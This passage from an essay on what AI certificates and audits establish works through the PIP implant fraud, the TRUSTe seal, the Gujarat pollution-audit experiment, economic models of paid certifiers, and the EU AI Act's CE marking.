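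For Smit and his colleagues, then, a certificate would be a document that gives hospitals reasons to buy some systems and avoid others. One hospital might act on it for fear of a lawsuit and another out of respect for the auditors, so a label can work among people who agree about little else. The account also explains how a label can stop influencing people while it remains formally valid. Hindriks and Guala mention a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers. It was still formally in force in 2010, when ten ministers proposed to repeal it, long after anyone had tried to enforce it. A certificate that no buyer, insurer or regulator asks for is in much the same position.

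Butchard and D'Amico (2015) reply in *Alone Together* that incentives cannot account for actions that people perform strictly as a group, and so cannot account for money or property. Smit and his colleagues deny this in *The Incentivized Action View of Institutional Facts and the Searlean View*. The dispute matters less for hospitals that decide separately what to buy. A more serious limitation here is that a hospital has the same incentive to buy a certified system whether or not the certifier judged it correctly. The incentive formula describes how people act once a certificate exists, but not what the certifier was trying to find out.

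### How a valid certificate can be wrong

The philosopher Ásta includes the certifier's aim in her account of social properties. She argues that a person has a social property because others have conferred it on her. When the property belongs to a formal institution, a full account of it specifies who confers it, what they do to confer it and when, and what feature they are trying to detect, which she calls the base property. The table applies her scheme to one of her own examples, the California driving licence, and to the invented hospital certificate.

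| | California driving licence | "Certified safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Who confers the status? | An official of the Department of Motor Vehicles | The certifier |
| What do they do? | Issue the licence | Issue the certificate |
| When? | After judging that the applicant meets the requirements | After an accredited auditor reports that the system passed T |
| What does the status permit? | The holder may drive | Hospitals may buy the system |
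| What is the base property? | Being fit to drive | Posing little danger to patients |

Ásta's central claim is that the authority only needs to take the object to have the base property, whether or not it does. She illustrates this with a baseball umpire, who must decide whether a pitch was a strike. The ball's path is a physical fact, and the umpire may misjudge it. If he calls a strike, the pitch is a strike for the purposes of the game, even if the ball was nowhere near the plate.

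The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a similar distinction in 1961 between a final decision and an infallible one. In a game without a scorer, players apply the scoring rule themselves and argue about the result. When they appoint a scorer, his rulings become final, but he is still trying to apply the same rule and can get it wrong. Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer announces, so he cannot make a mistake. Hart adds that people will tolerate occasional errors from an ordinary scorer, but if he ignores the rule often enough, they are no longer playing the same game.

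A certificate is valid if the right body issued it by the right procedure and has not withdrawn it. It is correct if the system has the property being certified. A hospital may rely on a valid certificate without repeating the tests, which makes the certificate useful, but the system may still be dangerous. Certifiers are like ordinary scorers in a game, whose rulings count even when they are mistaken. A certifier who treated validity and correctness as identical would be playing "scorer's discretion", where the score is whatever the scorer says it is, and hospitals would have no reason to care about the result.

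Certification schemes usually let the certifier withdraw a label when it learns that something is wrong, though the system stays certified until the certifier does so. This makes a certificate less final than an umpire's call, since most sports let a bad call stand after the match. It is also less final than an acquittal, since many legal systems refuse to retry an acquitted person even if conclusive evidence of guilt turns up later.

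How often certificates are wrong also depends on what one takes the base property to be. The table gives it as "posing little danger to patients", which is what the nurse cares about. A cautious certifier might say it was only trying to detect whether the system passed T. Suppose a dosing system passes every test in T fairly and then harms children, because T contains no cases involving children. The certificate was wrong on the nurse's reading, but on the cautious reading it was correct even though the system was unsafe. UL adopts the cautious reading when it limits its AI certificates to compliance with UL 3115. This reading protects the certifier from being accused of error, but it leaves the buyer to work out whether the test was any good.

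### The PIP breast implants

A medical scandal shows what happens when a product has a conferred status but lacks the base property. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. To put the CE marking on them, it needed approval from a notified body, and it appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company.

TÜV examined PIP's quality system, the procedures by which the company designed, made and checked its implants. It approved the system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times, according to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court. TÜV also examined the design of the implant, as PIP described it in a dossier, and certified it in March 2004. The dossier specified a silicone gel made by the company Nusil.

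By then PIP was filling many implants with an undeclared gel, which French criminal investigators established it had used since October 2002. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* describes the gel as a much cheaper industrial silicone that PIP used at random, so only some implants contained the proper gel. PIP kept its purchases of industrial gel out of its books. It also hid the gel whenever the certifiers came for their yearly checks, according to a statement from the Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence. This was easy because TÜV announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008 in advance. A software company could attempt the same deception by giving its auditor a version of a model with stronger safeguards than the one it sells.

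The fraud ended in March 2010, when inspectors from the French health products agency visited the factory and found that many implants contained the wrong gel. TÜV suspended its certificates. PIP went into liquidation within weeks, and the courts later convicted its managers of fraud. Health authorities in France and elsewhere advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because the gel was an irritant and the implants could rupture early.

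In Ásta's terms, TÜV was the authority. It conferred the status by issuing certificates after its audits, and the status allowed PIP to sell the implants. The base property was that PIP's procedures actually produced implants that met the legal requirements. The procedures stopped doing so in late 2002, but the implants kept the status for more than seven years afterwards. The 2004 design certificate is different because it may have been right about the design in the dossier, even though many of the implants that PIP sold under it did not follow that design.

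Because PIP mixed its gels at random, one implant could contain industrial silicone while another with the same marking did not. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000 but could not prove that her implants had contained industrial silicone, and they may have matched the certificate's description.

It is harder to establish what patients assumed. Newspaper reports written a decade later are weak evidence of what women believed before surgery, but they show how people outside the industry understood the label. The Cyprus Mail (2021) described the implants as "certified as safe" by TÜV, and an Associated Press report, Euronews' *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021), referred to "safety certificates". TÜV described its work much more narrowly. In TÜV Rheinland's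 *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), it maintained that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, "not to test the final products". A patient who reasoned like the nurse would have concluded that somebody had checked what was inside the implants, but nobody had done so for TÜV.

### What the courts decided

A German district court dismissed Schmitt's claim against TÜV in 2013 because she had proved neither an injury nor the presence of industrial gel, and because TÜV had no duty to make surprise visits or examine implants. The appeal court also ruled against her. It held that certification served only to meet the conditions for putting a product on the market and did not exist to protect patients. It also considered announced visits sufficient as long as nothing looked suspicious.

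Germany's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret the EU directive on medical devices. In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, the EU court rejected the appeal court's view of the purpose and held that a notified body takes part in the procedure to protect the device's end users. However, it largely agreed with TÜV about the duties. A notified body has no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. It must be alert, and if it has evidence that a device may break the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to decide whether the certificate can stand. National law determines whether it has to compensate patients when it fails to do so.

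Under this judgment, the certificate was meant to protect patients, so they were right to think the label concerned their safety, but the examination behind it did not have to include a single implant. The directive also told notified bodies to suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate that "should not have been issued", unless the manufacturer put matters right. This instruction makes sense only if a certificate issued by mistake is still a certificate. Some philosophers would say that an object has a status only if the authority would approve it under proper conditions, in which case PIP's implants only seemed to qualify. That view fits the patients' sense of having been deceived, but the directive fits Ásta's account better, since on her account the implants had the status and TÜV had to withdraw it.

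The remaining dispute was whether TÜV had missed a warning. In France, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015, but the Cour de cassation overturned that judgment, and the Aix court held TÜV liable when it reconsidered the case in February 2021. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court said TÜV should have noticed "the obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP bought and the number of implants it made. PIP's purchases of Nusil gel had dropped sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought none, yet it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. A Paris appeal court also ruled against TÜV in May 2021, in a case brought by 2,700 women.

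Sources differ on whether TÜV inspected PIP's business records. The German courts proceeded on the basis that it never had, and Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report that PIP had falsified invoices to make its purchases of medical gel look normal. The French courts relied on statements that TÜV's auditors gave to criminal investigators. The auditors said that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and they acknowledged having checked the purchasing department's accounts. If they did check those accounts, they had access to evidence that purchases of medical gel were missing.

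TÜV argued that the gap was visible only in hindsight, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel from the many materials PIP ordered, work out how much of it each type of implant needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV also cited a report by the French health authorities, according to which PIP's silicone implants ruptured about as often as other makers' between 2002 and 2007, at a cumulative rate of roughly 0.04%. The figures rose only at the end of 2009. If that is right, someone who judged the certificate by rupture figures would have thought it sound for most of the time the fraud went on.

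In May 2023 the Cour de cassation rejected the argument about the accounts. It called the mismatch between gel and implants an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. The medical newspaper *Le Quotidien du Médecin* reported the decision as the final confirmation of TÜV's liability. TÜV instead stressed that the court had quashed all or part of the earlier judgments and sent the dispute to another appeal court, in Lyon, and noted that the criminal courts had recognised TÜV as one of PIP's victims. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 in which the Cour de cassation held that the certifier could be liable, insofar as it should have carried out inspections that were unannounced or prompted by the facts.

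The reason for the partial quashing in 2023 bears on the difference between a wrong certificate and a careless certifier. The Aix court had blamed TÜV's failings for PIP's use of the CE marking from April 2001. But it had also found that the fraud began in late 2002, and that TÜV should have spotted the discrepancy at an audit in November 2004. The Cour de cassation held that these findings contradicted each other, because TÜV's failure to notice the fraud could not have had consequences before the fraud began. On the Aix court's dates, PIP had been selling fraudulent implants for about two years before TÜV missed the discrepancy, and TÜV issued the design certificate during that period.

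## Where does a certifier get its authority?

A certifier has authority when other people act on its verdicts without repeating the examination. Authority in this sense depends on how those people behave, so a certifier can have it while being wrong, as TÜV did when it certified the implant maker PIP. PIP sold implants filled with the wrong gel for more than seven years, and surgeons relied on TÜV's certificates instead of testing the gel themselves.

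One reason people defer to a certifier is that the law may leave them no choice. The breast implant maker PIP, for example, needed approval from a notified body, whatever anyone thought of the work of TÜV, the body it used. A higher body may also have accredited the certifier, which reassures people who can't judge the certifier's competence themselves.

A certifier may get its authority from a record of expertise. UL has tested electrical products for more than a century, so a buyer who has never heard of UL 3115 may still trust the UL Mark because they have seen it on toasters. But skill at testing toasters is weak evidence of skill at testing software that plans a data centre's electricity use, and nobody has a long record of certifying AI.

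Finally, a label may gain authority because buyers and insurers risk their own money on it. If a large bank refuses to buy AI agents that lack a particular certificate, vendors will get the certificate, and smaller buyers may start asking for it because the bank does. No government or accreditor has to approve. But a buyer who copies the bank adds to the label's authority without adding evidence that the label is reliable.

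### The chain behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how a company manages AI, gets much of its authority from accreditation. A joint committee of ISO and the IEC, two non-governmental organisations, wrote the standard. Private certifiers issue the certificates, and buyers might reasonably question whether to trust them, since they compete for the business of the companies they judge.

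Certifiers are supposed to get their authority from national accreditation bodies, which vet them and since 2025 have had a standard for doing so, ISO/IEC 42006. In January 2026 the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited BSI to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, making it the first certifier to qualify under the UKAS scheme, according to CEPA. Sensiba, an American audit firm that the US accreditor ANAB accredited in May 2025, dates ANAB's first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to September 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed.

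BSI examines how a company manages AI, and UKAS examines how BSI carries out its audits. Neither has to find out whether the company's chatbot gives dangerous advice. Adding another accreditor above UKAS would give a buyer more assurance about UKAS but not about the chatbot.

The British government has appointed UKAS as the national accreditation body, and accreditation bodies in different countries also evaluate one another. UKAS's authority therefore ultimately rests on a government and a group of peers, and nobody has proved that either is reliable.

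Hart, whose scorer example appeared earlier, described the same structure in law. An official can justify a local by-law by citing a statute, and the statute by citing the rule that whatever Parliament enacts is law. No higher rule makes that rule valid. It is the ultimate rule because judges and officials in fact use it to decide what counts as law. Certification chains also end in a practice of acceptance, but certifiers can earn acceptance by being accurate, because a verdict, unlike a statute, can be checked against what the certified products actually do. A short chain with this check may deserve more trust than a long one without it.

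### AIUC-1: a very short chain

Nearly every question about the authority of AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents, is a question about AIUC, the company that owns the standard.

| Task | ISO/IEC 42001 in Britain | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | ISO and the IEC | AIUC, with a consortium of contributors |
| Examining the applicant | A private certifier, such as BSI | Outside auditors for documents and procedures, AIUC for technical tests |
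| Issuing the certificate | The same private certifier | AIUC |
| Accrediting the examiners | UKAS | AIUC |
| Selling related insurance | Not part of the scheme | AIUC |

AIUC describes its certification, AIUC-1, as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is a widely used type of report on how a service provider protects its customers' data. It gets its authority partly from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs it, whereas AIUC-1 has no such backing. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser observes that AIUC accredits the auditors itself, so AIUC-1 is called a "standard" on AIUC's own authority.

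AIUC has instead gathered support from respected organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance lists Stanford, MIT, Google Cloud, Cisco and itself among the technical contributors to the AIUC-1 standard. It also lets certified companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its public register of vendors, which it calls "the publicly available source of truth for trusted AI and Cloud". Because the Alliance helped to develop the standard, the listing is not an independent second opinion, though a buyer might take it for one.

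Accredited auditors lend their reputations too, and they profit if the label succeeds. Sensiba announced that it had received provisional accreditation, with AIUC still observing its first audit, and named five other audit firms in the scheme, including BDO and Grant Thornton. In the same announcement, Sensiba advertises AIUC-1 as the "most technically grounded certification available for AI agents today" and invites readers to order a preliminary assessment. According to Sensiba's more informative description of the procedure, an auditor reviews the agent's production code, settings and logs, and the agent then faces thousands of hostile prompts before AIUC issues a certificate.

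Sensiba also mentions a consortium of more than 250 security chiefs from large companies. Companies like theirs buy AI agents, so their involvement may give the label more authority than any accreditor could. But an outsider can't tell from it how many of them require the certificate in their own contracts.

Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the results of AIUC's latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also warns that vendors can satisfy some of the safety and societal-harm controls with documents alone. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so two agents with the same label may have met different versions of it.

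The main criticism of AIUC is about its incentives. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. The closest precedent Zeltser gives is the credit rating industry, where companies pay the agencies that rate their debt, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Vendors also choose which accredited auditor examines them, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient.

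AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives it the opposite incentive, because AIUC loses money if an agent it has certified causes a loss it has insured. This is a serious argument, since few certifiers lose money when they are wrong. But the incentive is weak if many certified vendors buy no insurance from AIUC, if AIUC passes most of the risk to other insurers, or if the policies exclude the harms that a relying party fears. Insurance also rewards AIUC for knowing the risk, not necessarily for publishing it. An insurer that discovers a weakness in an agent can raise the premium and still let the agent keep its label.

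### Why a paid certifier may reveal almost nothing

Economists usually explain certification as a way to inform buyers about quality they can't see. Sellers often know more about a product than buyers do. If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they offer an average price for all of them. Sellers of the best products may then leave the market, which lowers the average quality and pushes the price down again. George Akerlof described this spiral in 1970, using the example of used cars. *AI Certification*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of a 2021 paper by Peter Cihon and three co-authors, applies the idea to AI. People outside an AI company can't see what goes on inside it, and a certificate can give them some of that information and reward the company for behaving well.

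This explanation assumes that the certifier wants to pass on what it learns. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri studied a certifier that has no competitors and cares only about profit. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999), he shows that in a class of markets, such a certifier would reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and could still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

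A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose product quality ranges from 0 to 1, with every level equally common. Each seller knows the quality of her own product, but buyers can't see it and pay a price equal to the average quality they expect. An unsold product is worth nothing to its seller, so without a certifier, every product sells for ½.

A certifier now offers a label for a fee of ½ and gives it to anyone who pays. Suppose buyers assume that only a worthless product would lack the label. Then:

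1. An unlabelled product sells for 0.
2. Sellers therefore buy the label, because they have nothing to lose by paying for it. (A certifier that wanted to be sure of them could charge a penny less.)
3. Since practically every product has the label, buyers who see it learn nothing, and still expect a quality of ½.
4. A labelled product sells for ½, and the seller hands the whole amount to the certifier.

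The label raises the price of every product from 0 to ½ without carrying any information. Buyers pay the same as before, and the certifier takes everything that sellers used to earn. Buyers are also right to assume that an unlabelled product is worthless. A seller whose product is worth 0 gains nothing from paying the fee, so she may as well stay out, and hers is then the only product without a label.

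This result agrees with a general formula in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023). The most a certifier can earn per seller is the average quality minus what sellers could get without the certifier, here ½ − 0. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) obtains the same outcome in a market where buyers also choose how much to buy. The fee in its example is ¼ instead of ½, but the certifier again takes everything and creates no value.

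The certifier could be more informative by awarding the label only to products with a quality of at least ½, or by publishing each product's exact quality. The table shows the best it could do under each policy if it charges every customer the same fee.

| What the certifier reveals | Who buys the label | Price with the label | Price without it | Fee | Average income per seller in the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
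| Nothing | Practically everyone | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Whether quality is at least ½ | The better half | ¾ | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| Exact quality | The better half | The product's quality | ¼ | ¼ | ⅛ |

A pass mark of ½ makes both labelled and unlabelled products more valuable, because buyers no longer assume that unlabelled ones are worthless. The label still adds ½ to the price, so the certifier can't raise its fee, and it has lost half its customers. Publishing exact quality is worse for the certifier, since a product only slightly above average gains little from the label and its seller won't pay much for it.

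A certifier profits from setting a minimal standard when some products do more harm than good. Suppose quality runs from −1 to 1. If the certifier labels everything, a labelled product is worth 0 on average and nobody will pay for it. The certifier earns most by refusing products below 0 and giving all the others the same label. A certifier of AI agents that did this would reject agents that no informed buyer would want, but its label would not distinguish a barely acceptable agent from an excellent one.

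Real labels are often this coarse. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers with pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use, whereas the label the government requires on large appliances gives the actual consumption. A certifier can have reasons other than greed for using a pass/fail label, since simple labels are easier to read and vendors have legitimate secrets.

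The certifier of the empty label has authority only because buyers treat a missing label as a bad sign. If they assumed instead that unlabelled products were of average quality, those products would sell for ½ and nobody would need the label. A seller who bought one anyway would gain nothing, even if buyers took it as proof of perfect quality, because she would receive 1 and pay ½ for the label, leaving her with the same ½. The certifier would then have no authority, although its tests would be the same. Vendors who advertise that careful companies get certified encourage buyers to see a missing label as a bad sign, whether or not the label justifies that belief.

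Several of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. One is that quality is fixed, whereas AI vendors can improve their products. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that sellers have no reason to invest in quality unless the certifier reveals some information, and presents this as the limit of Lizzeri's result. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that when sellers choose their quality, a certifier raises it, but not as much as if buyers had full information.

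The model also assumes that sellers know exactly how good their products are, whereas the maker of an AI agent may not know how it will behave in a customer's systems. Celik and Strausz study sellers who have only partial knowledge of their products' quality. They conclude that a monopoly certifier would reveal everything sellers already know but limit new testing. The certifier can draw out what sellers know by offering certificates at several prices, because each seller's choice shows how good she believes her product to be. New tests are less profitable because the certifier has to leave more of the gains to sellers with good prospects. AI vendors are themselves unaware of much of the danger, so the missing tests might be the ones buyers need most.

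After the 2008 crisis, American reformers proposed that credit rating agencies charge a flat fee in advance, so that they would earn no more from a good rating than from a bad one. Pollrich and Strausz find that a certifier that can vary its fee with the result could publish exact quality and earn its maximum profit, by charging the best products the most. A certifier restricted to a flat fee has to publish less precise results to earn as much. Their model leaves out dishonest certifiers, the reason the reformers wanted flat fees.

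Competition might make labels more informative, but only if buyers can tell a strict certifier from a lenient one. Lizzeri shows that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. But several certifiers now sell the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a company that only wants the certificate may prefer the cheapest and least demanding certifier. Zeltser describes this problem with SOC 2, where promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the credibility of the reports.

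### The TRUSTe seal

Buyers may fail to tell the difference for years. In the late 1990s a group of well-regarded companies and activists founded TRUSTe to certify that websites protected their visitors' privacy. Its seal had a good early record, and Microsoft and eBay displayed it. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed private schemes of this kind as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

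Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether TRUSTe's certification identified trustworthy sites. For about half a million of the most popular websites, he compared TRUSTe's January 2006 membership list with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that checked websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

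Of 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) failed, compared with 2.5% of sites without it, so a site with the seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. One certified company made advertising software that installed itself without permission and disguised itself as a printer driver to avoid removal. Another certified site caused a single test address to receive 485 emails a week.

Edelman explains why this makes the seal worse than useless as evidence. By Bayes' rule, a label should increase a buyer's confidence only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones:

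P(label | trustworthy) > P(label | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing it. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. A dubious site has more to gain from a seal than an already trusted site does, and TRUSTe's checks, which relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves, did little to keep dubious sites out.

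TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, calling its process rigorous and saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before receiving the seal. These figures suggest that the label carried some information, unlike the label in Lizzeri's example. But they describe the certification process, and its results could still have been bad if the applicants were a bad group to begin with.

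A better objection is that SiteAdvisor did not measure what TRUSTe certified. A site could send its members hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. In the terms used for PIP, many of the seals may have been correct on a cautious reading, as statements about privacy rules, but wrong as most visitors read them. Edelman defends using SiteAdvisor by arguing that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. To check whether certified sites failed more often only because they were more complex, he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and the difference remained.

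A rival seal from BBBOnLine, which examined its applicants more thoroughly, did better, with only 3 of its 287 sites failing. These numbers are too small to establish statistically that its members were safer than other sites, but the overall comparison showed no sign of TRUSTe's problem. Because of its careful approach, BBBOnLine built up a backlog of applications, attracted few members and eventually stopped accepting new ones.

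TRUSTe's seal also seems to have got worse with time. None of the 28 sites that held it in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were. (This percentage is lower than 5.4% because it includes less popular sites.) Edelman had no ratings from the 1990s, so he assumed that sites had not changed. If he is right, the first members' reputation helped sell the seal to later, less trustworthy ones. TRUSTe had little reason to stop this, since it earned fees from the sites it certified. It reportedly revoked only two seals in ten years, and after 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and the time of the study, it had not required any member to change anything. Its terms and conditions also forbade visitors to rely on its certifications.

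Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, cite TRUSTe as a warning for anyone who certifies AI agents. They fear that certifiers may be incompetent or too close to their customers, and propose that somebody oversee them and make them disclose how they work. The comparison is fair when an AI label is voluntary, is paid for by the vendor, and owes its reputation to early members such as large technology companies. It is less fair to schemes that test the product. AIUC sends thousands of hostile prompts to an agent, whereas TRUSTe often took an applicant's word. The people relying on the label also differ. A bank's security team can read an audit report and ask questions, but few consumers did so before signing up for free gifts online.

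Edelman could show that the seal was misleading because SiteAdvisor had rated certified and uncertified sites in the same way. Repeating his study for AI agents would require comparable failure records for certified and uncertified agents. If only certified vendors have to report incidents, certified agents will look worse than they are. If vendors can keep incidents secret, every label will look reliable.

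### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses it

TRUSTe, PIP's certifier and the ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers are all paid by the organisations they examine. Many people suspect that this corrupts audits. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

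Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. The scheme had almost every formal safeguard. A court had ordered it, auditors needed the regulator's approval, renewed every two years, and their teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. No auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently inventing their measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely read them, so the auditors had legal standing but little authority in the sense used here.

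The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Independent engineers returned without warning to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
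- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more (52,500 rupees) than the least accurate (35,000).

The other plants kept the old audit system. Late in the second year, the engineers checked a sample of them too and found that the auditors' reports were often false. For particles in smoke, auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

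Under the new system, such false reports fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement wasn't simply due to better auditors joining the new system. Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose.

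The experiment can't show that payment alone was to blame, because the researchers introduced the changes together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If a plant still chose its auditor, for instance, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with a central fund. The evidence for the accuracy bonus is separate but weaker. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else might have caused the jump. The researchers also caution that auditors and the engineers who checked them might have begun to collude if the system had lasted longer.

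AI certification shares the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An AI vendor chooses and pays its ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, and chooses its AIUC-1 auditor from an approved list. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor, and they mention ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation doesn't remove the problem, since Gujarat's auditors also had official approval. Reputation may help more in AI, where a few well-known firms do much of the auditing and have a lot to lose. Even in Gujarat, there was some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more. But Duflo and colleagues note that recent American history, including the failures of the large rating agencies, gives little reason to rely on reputation alone.

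The remedy is harder to apply to AI. If two engineers measure the same chimney with the same instruments and one reports half as much smoke as the other, somebody has probably made a mistake or lied. Two honest and careful auditors of an AI agent may get different results, because the agent can respond differently each time it runs and its maker may have updated it between their visits. Auditors of AI also judge matters that no instrument can measure, such as whether a company takes its own risk assessments seriously. Surprise rechecks would therefore work best for technical tests on a preserved version of the system. Random assignment also has a drawback, because an auditor may need months to understand a complicated AI company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

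The plants probably cleaned up because they feared what the regulator would do with honest reports. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for plants just above the limit, and those plants changed little. A software company that fails a voluntary audit may lose only the label, so a more honest auditor would give it less reason to change than the plants had, unless a customer, an insurer or a government made the failure expensive.

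## What do regulators attach to a certificate or an audit?

Governments can attach legal consequences to a failed audit. One way to compare their rules is by what someone may do, or may no longer do, after a certifier grants, refuses or withdraws a certificate or an auditor delivers a report. In Europe, the result will soon determine whether a company may sell a high-risk AI product. In the United States, the result itself has very few legal consequences.

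| Regime | Who examines, and what they issue | Effect of a good result | Effect of a bad, missing or withdrawn result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The provider or a notified body; a declaration and the CE marking | The provider may sell the system across the EU | The provider may not sell it; authorities can order a recall and impose a fine |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission, if it chooses; no certificate | None, since the provider needs no prior approval | The Commission can restrict or recall the model and impose a fine |
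| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | An independent auditor, every year; a report | The developer has met its duty to undergo an audit | A developer that skips the audit breaks the law, but no licence depends on the result |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No compulsory outside audit; the developer publishes its own safety framework | None | A developer that violates its own framework risks a fine |
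| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator; an assessment | No legal effect | No legal effect |
| California SB 813 | Independent verification organisations, under standards still to come | Apparently none yet; early drafts offered protection in lawsuits | Apparently none yet |
| US consumer-protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), when it suspects a misleading claim; no certificate | None | The FTC can act against the seller |

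### What the CE marking declares

Take the hiring tool from earlier, which ranks job applicants. Before selling it in the EU, its maker (the "provider") will have to take these steps:

1. The provider works out whether the system is high-risk. The AI Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses. A provider can escape the category by documenting that its system performs only a minor task, but not if the system profiles people, as a tool that ranks applicants does.
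2. It makes the system meet the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
3. It may follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to turn these general requirements into technical detail. Once the Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it enjoys a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must then treat the system as meeting the requirements that the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.
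4. It carries out a conformity assessment, which for a hiring tool means checking its own quality system and technical documents against the Act. No outsider takes part.
5. It signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the system's compliance, registers the system in an EU database and applies the CE marking.

Step 4 is stricter for some systems. A company that sells facial recognition may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise a notified body must examine its quality system and documents. AI in medical devices goes through the procedure for medical devices, and PIP's implants got the same CE marking that way.

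The provider applies the marking to indicate that the system conforms to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and to any other EU product law that calls for the mark. A buyer can't infer from it that anyone outside the company has looked at the system, or that the system is harmless. The Act requires that the risk remaining after all precautions be "judged to be acceptable", but gives no number. The provider therefore makes the first judgement about how much risk to tolerate, which no examination can settle. The Act also recognises that a system can comply with every requirement and still endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Such a system would deserve its marking, unlike PIP's implants, but authorities could still order the provider to fix or withdraw it.

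Importers and distributors must also check for the marking before they pass a system on, so a missing mark can stop a sale even if no official notices. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Notified bodies have much the same duty to suspend or withdraw certificates as TÜV had in the PIP case.

None of this applies to the hiring tool yet. The EU has postponed the rules for listed uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, largely because the harmonised standards were late. Until December 2027, an employer can buy the tool without a CE marking. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no presumption of conformity with the Act, because that standard is not harmonised under it.

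### General-purpose models and their makers' definitions

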